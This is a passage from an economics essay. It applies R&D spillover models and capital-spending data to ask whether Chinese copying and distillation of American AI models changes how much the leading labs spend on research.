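*P* = *a* − *bQ*

where *Q* is their combined output. Each firm's cost of making one unit is

*A* − *x* − *βy*

where *x* is its own research, *y* is its rival's research and *β* is the share of the rival's research that leaks to it. Research costs *gx*²/2, so each extra unit of research costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce.

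Suppose that *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and *g* = 2. If both firms leak equally, each does best with

*x* = 10(2 − *β*) / [9 − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)]

The first three rows of the table come from this formula. The last two come from a version of the model in which only the leader's research leaks.

| What leaks | Leader's research | Follower's research | Joint research bill | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
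|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.86 | 2.86 | 16.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Half of both firms' research | 2.22 | 2.22 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| All of both firms' research | 1.43 | 1.43 | 4.1 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Half of the leader's research | 1.33 | 4.00 | 17.8 | 5.3 | 20.0 |
| All of the leader's research | 0.71 | 4.29 | 18.9 | 4.1 | 23.0 |

When both firms' research leaks, both do less of it, consistent with the fifth premise. As Spence argued, leaks also reduce the research spending needed for a given cost reduction. Each firm's unit cost falls by 2.86 whether everything leaks or nothing does, but the firms' combined research spending is only a quarter as large when everything leaks.

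When only the leader's research leaks, the leader cuts its research even more. An extra unit of research raises the leader's sales by two thirds of a unit if nothing leaks, but by only half a unit if half of that research leaks, because the leak also makes the follower more competitive. The leader also faces a follower that does more research than before.

The follower does more research because it sells more. A cut in unit cost saves money on every unit a firm makes, so a firm with higher sales gains more from it. If nothing leaks, the leader's research only hurts the follower, by making the leader a stronger competitor. If half of it leaks, the benefit to the follower exactly cancels the harm, so the follower does as much research as it would against a rival that did none. If all of it leaks, the leader's research helps the follower more than it hurts.

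In this model, one-way leakage raises the two sides' combined spending by 9–16%. A Chinese laboratory could behave like the follower here. If copying gave it a better AI model and more customers, each further improvement would earn it more, so it would have a stronger reason to pay for one.

### A follower with a fixed target

A follower that only wants to reach a certain level does less research of its own as more of the leader's research leaks. Suppose it wants to cut its unit cost by 2.86, the same amount it would cut with no leaks. If the leader does 2.86 units of research and half of it leaks, the follower needs only 1.43 units of its own, and its research bill falls from 8.2 to 2.0. If everything leaks, it needs to do no research.

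The leader then has no reason to cut back, as long as it understands what the follower is doing. The follower will reach its target either way, so leaks save the follower money without making it a stronger competitor. The leader's best choice is still 2.86. Copying therefore reduces the follower's spending but not the leader's, which is nearly the opposite of what happens when the follower wants to maximize profit.

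A government that mainly wants models good enough for its factories and hospitals resembles the follower with a target, at least until it raises the target. A laboratory that competes for customers worldwide resembles the follower that maximizes profit. China has both, so leaks could lead Beijing to spend less and Chinese companies to spend more.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the two firms are equally good at research. When half of the leader's research leaks, the follower's unit cost falls by 4.67 and the leader's by only 1.33, so the follower ends up well ahead. Nothing like this has happened in AI. Lukatch and Plasmans extend the model to firms of different sizes in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (2000). Amir and Wooders study one-way leakage in *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research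 Joint Ventures* (2000), and let the firms' choices determine which one innovates and which one imitates.

The model also lets the follower buy as much research as it wants, which a country short of chips can't do. Suppose the follower can do at most two units of research. It would like to do more whether or not the leader's research leaks, so it does two units in both cases. The leader does 3.20 units if nothing leaks and 1.78 if half of its research leaks, and their combined spending falls from 14.2 to 7.2. A chip shortage can therefore restore the conclusion that leaks make the two sides race less overall, though only the leader cuts back.

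In the economic model, leaks also reach the follower instantly. In practice, an AI leader can sell a new model for several months before the follower matches it, so a leak of half its research would cost the leader less than the table indicates. How much less depends on how quickly an AI model loses its value.

### Why being caught can make a leader spend more

Other economists argue that a close rival gives a leader a reason to spend more. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two firms compete, and one that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much more it would earn after an innovation than it earns now. A firm that is level with its rival earns little because the two compete on price, so it has more to gain from getting ahead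 than a leader has from extending its lead.

In the simplest version, innovations are so large that a leader one step ahead does no research until its rival catches up. Two firms that are level each do research at a rate *x* that satisfies

*x*²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x* = *W*

where *r* is the interest rate, *h* is how often leaks alone would let a laggard catch up, and *W* is the extra profit from getting ahead, relative to the cost of research. Leaks work like a higher interest rate. They make the firm expect to hold its lead for less time, so it spends less on trying to get one.

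The next table uses made-up values: an interest rate of 5% a year, a gain of 0.5 from getting ahead and a gain of 0.3 from catching up.

| Catch-ups a year from leaks alone, *h* | Research by each firm when level | Share of time the firms are level | Advances in the best technology per year | Joint research bill (100 with no leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 23% | 0.45 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 42% | 0.50 | 54 |
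| 1 | 0.40 | 61% | 0.49 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 82% | 0.38 | 13 |

Moderate leakage makes the best technology advance slightly faster, even though the firms spend only about half as much. They spend less each time they compete for the lead, but they compete for it more often, and the laggard needs to pay for less catch-up research. When leaks are very common, getting ahead is hardly worth the effort, so progress slows.

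This model is therefore consistent with the fifth premise about spending. A firm that expects to be copied will spend less to get ahead, but once a rival has caught up, the former leader starts spending again. An American laboratory might increase its budget in response to a strong Chinese AI model, even if it would have spent more without leaks.

The main evidence for this theory is about competition, not copying. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, with lower margins meaning more competition, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The peak was close to the median level of competition, where companies kept about 5% of sales as profit after paying for capital.

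Innovation might also affect competition, for instance if a successful inventor drove out its rivals. To account for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from privatization, the European single market and the work of Britain's competition authority, and they found the same pattern. Their explanation is that competition encourages innovation by firms that are level with their rivals and discourages it in laggards. When they used research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. This weakness is important here because the fifth premise is about spending.

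### When each discovery builds on the last

A leader can also gain from being copied if its copiers make discoveries that it can use. In *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation*, Bessen and Maskin (2000) wanted to explain why the software, computer and semiconductor industries had been so innovative even though firms copied each other quickly and patents gave little protection. In their model, each innovation builds on the one before, and two firms working in different ways are more likely to find the next one than one firm alone.

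Suppose that each new generation of a product is worth 10, an attempt to develop it costs 1.5, and each firm's attempt has an 80% chance of success. Copying is free, and when both firms sell the product each gets 40% of its value. These are the expected profits over the whole series of innovations:

| What the rival does | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the market | 32.5 | 0 |
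| Copies but does no research | 8.5 | 16 |
| Copies and does its own research | 58.5 | 58.5 |

The leader does very badly against a rival that only copies, but it does better against a rival that both copies and does research than it would with no rival at all. The rival also earns more by doing both than by only copying. If there were only one innovation to find, the rival would only copy, because its own research would add little to the chance of success. When there is a long series of innovations to find, its research also helps keep the series going.

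The example exaggerates the benefit, because in this model progress stops forever if nobody finds the next innovation, while in AI a failed training run usually means a delay. In the model, a single firm can expect four innovations before progress stops, and two firms can expect 24. The result also depends on each attempt's chance of success. If it were only 50%, the leader would earn 6 with a rival that copied and did research, less than the 7 it would earn alone.

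Bessen and Maskin tested the idea on American software. Courts greatly strengthened patent protection for programs in the 1980s, which should have increased research according to the usual theory. Instead, research stagnated or declined in the industries and firms that patented most. This is evidence against the view that stronger protection always leads to more research, but it comes from one episode in a fast-changing industry, and other changes may also have affected research.

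A leader's response to a fast follower depends on what the follower contributes. American laboratories may get something back for what they leak to DeepSeek, because it publishes methods they can use, but they get nothing from a company that only distils other companies' models.

### Separating spillovers from lost business

When a company does research, its rivals and other companies may learn from the work, but they may also lose customers to that company. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on American firms to separate the two effects. This was possible because firms that use similar technology don't always compete for the same customers, and vice versa. To estimate the effects of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for reasons unrelated to a firm's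 prospects.

Bloom and colleagues found that the benefit to other firms was much larger than the harm from lost business. The total return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it, so the average firm kept no more than about half of the value it created. Keeping such a limited share evidently doesn't stop firms from doing research, but we can't tell from this result how much more they would have done if they had kept everything. Economists still disagree about whether spillovers reduce research in practice.

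*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* makes the same comparison for AI models, using sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. It estimates that a new model takes about $3 of business from rivals for every $4 of benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay. By that measure, AI companies invest less than would be best for society, even though they take business from each other. The estimate depends on a standard but restrictive model of how buyers choose, and it doesn't count any harm that AI might do.

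### How much a copier can take from an AI leader

A leading model has lost most of its market share by the time a Chinese laboratory matches it. On OpenRouter, its share of revenue falls by about 7% a week, halving within twelve weeks of the launch period and dropping by 96% in the first year. If we add up a model's market share over its whole life, about 60% of the total comes in the first three months, 84% in the first six and 91% in the first eight. These periods are roughly the lags that researchers have measured for Chinese models.

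In dollars, the leader has more left to lose because the market is growing. If the market grows as fast as the largest AI developers' revenue, a leading model earns about two thirds of its first-year revenue in the first six months. A follower that arrives at six months threatens the remaining third and any later revenue, but newer American models are also competing for those customers.

Expected Chinese copying should therefore have only a modest effect on whether an American laboratory builds its next model. But the same study estimates that the capability a developer carries into its later models loses only about 40–50% of its value each year. A leaked training method could cost the leader much more than a copied model, because the leader would have used the method in several later models.

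These figures also show why cutting back is risky for a leader. A developer that stops improving its models loses customers at the rate that rivals improve theirs. The half-life of a leading model's share is nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, while in translation the leading models' share doesn't decline at all. OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most large companies do, so the average decline across the whole market may be slower.

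Cheap followers can also push a leader towards harder tasks. According to figures that the measurement company Larridin gave Osmonbekov, recent Chinese models handle about 75% of its customers' engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models still do better on the most complex tasks. If customers move their ordinary work to cheaper models, the leader must earn more of its revenue from work that only the best models can do, which gives it a strong reason to stay ahead.

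### Spending after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 provides a rough test of the fifth premise. R1 matched o1 on some tests after only four months, so American companies had good reason to expect faster copying. If that expectation reduced their spending, we might see a slowdown in 2025 and 2026.

Spending did not slow after R1. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $32 billion in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's rose from $28 billion to $39 billion and then to $72 billion. Both companies increased their spending by a larger percentage in the year after R1 than in the year before it. The depreciation study cites plans by the four largest American cloud companies to spend about $325 billion in 2025 and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. By April 2026, a Fortune article that Osmonbekov cites was predicting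 about $700 billion for the year.

Chinese companies also announced more spending. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. It said this was more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. This fits the model in which a follower that benefits from leaks does more research. It also fits a simpler explanation, that R1 convinced Chinese executives and officials that their companies could compete.

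But capital spending is a poor test of the premise. Most of it pays for chips and data centres, which companies use to serve customers as well as to do research. Rivals can't copy a data centre, so a leader worried about leaks might well spend more on data centres and less on finding new methods. Capital spending would then rise even if the premise were true.

Besides changing how quickly companies expected to be copied, R1 also showed that reasoning models could be fairly cheap, which may have increased demand for AI and for the computers that run it. The American companies were also racing each other. A company that expected DeepSeek to copy it in four months but OpenAI to overtake it in two would have had little reason to slow down because of DeepSeek.

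OpenAI's and Anthropic's research budgets kept growing quickly after DeepSeek released R1, so any effect of expected copying was too small to stop that growth. We can't tell whether the budgets would have grown even faster if the companies hadn't expected to be copied.

A better test would compare different kinds of research at the same laboratory. If the premise is right, the laboratory should move money from work that rivals can copy quickly to work they can't. No leading laboratory publishes its budget in enough detail to check this.

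### Spending on compute instead of ideas

In the two-firm model, research that doesn't leak raises the leader's sales by a third more than research that half leaks, and by twice as much as research that leaks completely. A leader that can choose where to spend should therefore favour whatever leaks less, which in AI is mainly compute.

Distillation lets a follower copy some of the benefit of the leader's training compute, but the follower still needs chips of its own. A leader with many more chips can also get more out of an idea that both sides know. This may be why large American companies can tolerate a good deal of leakage, which harms them far less than a rival copying their data centres would.

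The shift towards compute makes the race more expensive without necessarily making it faster. It also suits the United States better than China, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese company can buy in response.

### Keeping models and findings secret

A leader can keep more of the value of its research by publishing less. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. Anthropic said the evidence could speed up other developers. A laboratory loses few sales by withholding such findings, but outsiders then find it harder to check its claims about its own progress.

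A laboratory loses more by withholding a finished model. A model released three months late has to compete with rivals that have had three more months to improve. At the rate of decline on OpenRouter, it would start with about 40% of the market share it would have had if released on time. The laboratory can still use the model for its own research during the delay, which may be worthwhile if the model is especially useful for building the next one.

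Secrecy also affects how the follower behaves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that could both gain from slowing down, because advancing faster than safety research allows might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm's new capabilities stay hidden until release, it can build a larger lead before the other responds. This makes breaking an agreement to slow down more tempting and the agreement harder to sustain.

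*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop only once and may take time to notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow soon enough, and both may race until there is a disaster. If they notice faster, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would prefer to stop second. When the firms only partly trust each other, noticing faster can make things worse, because waiting for the other to stop first becomes less risky.

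Both models are about speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out the direct cost of development, so we can't use it to estimate how much either side would spend. But it suggests a problem with using secrecy to prevent copying. A follower that can't see what the leader has may assume that the leader is further ahead than it is, and keep spending when it would otherwise have slowed down.

### Government action against copying

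Governments can help developers keep more of the returns from their research by making copying harder. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models. Osmonbekov reports that the agencies valued the capabilities taken since 2024 at billions of dollars. The agencies also said that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its model's training cost, which the company had put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

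If enforcement stops copying, the leader should spend more on research. In the two-firm model, stopping a one-way leak of half the leader's research raises the leader's research from 1.33 to 2.86. The follower's response depends on its aim. A follower that maximizes profit cuts its research from 4.00 to 2.86, because it has fewer sales to spread the cost over. One with a fixed target of 2.86 doubles its research from 1.43, because it has to replace the research it used to copy. If a chip shortage limits the follower to two units of research, its research doesn't change, and the two firms' combined spending doubles because the leader spends more.

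Enforcement against distillation can't restore revenue the leader lost for other reasons. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to cut the computation in one important part of a language model about tenfold. If Chinese models are cheap mainly because of work like this, ending distillation completely would still leave American companies with cheap competitors.

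### Borrowing in both directions

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. They don't need to distil these models, since anyone can download them.

In the two-firm model, even a fairly small flow of research from the follower back to the leader makes a large difference. In the table, half of the leader's research leaks to the follower, and the share of the follower's research that flows back varies.

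| Share of the follower's research that flows back | Leader's research | Follower's research | Joint research bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | 4.00 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 1.60 | 3.53 | 15.0 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 2.95 | 12.3 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 2.22 | 9.9 |

Even when only 10% of the follower's research flows back to the leader, the two firms together spend less than the 16.3 they spend when nothing leaks. The follower does less research because some of it helps its rival. The leader does more than it would if nothing flowed back, because the follower does less research and that research hurts the leader less.

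The share that flows back to the leading laboratories is probably small. An American start-up that builds a programming tool on a Chinese model avoids the cost of training one, but Anthropic already has better models and would learn little from most Chinese releases. It would learn more from a new way to save compute, and DeepSeek has published several. Chinese companies could reduce this flow by keeping their best models closed, but they would lose the customers and researchers that open releases attract.
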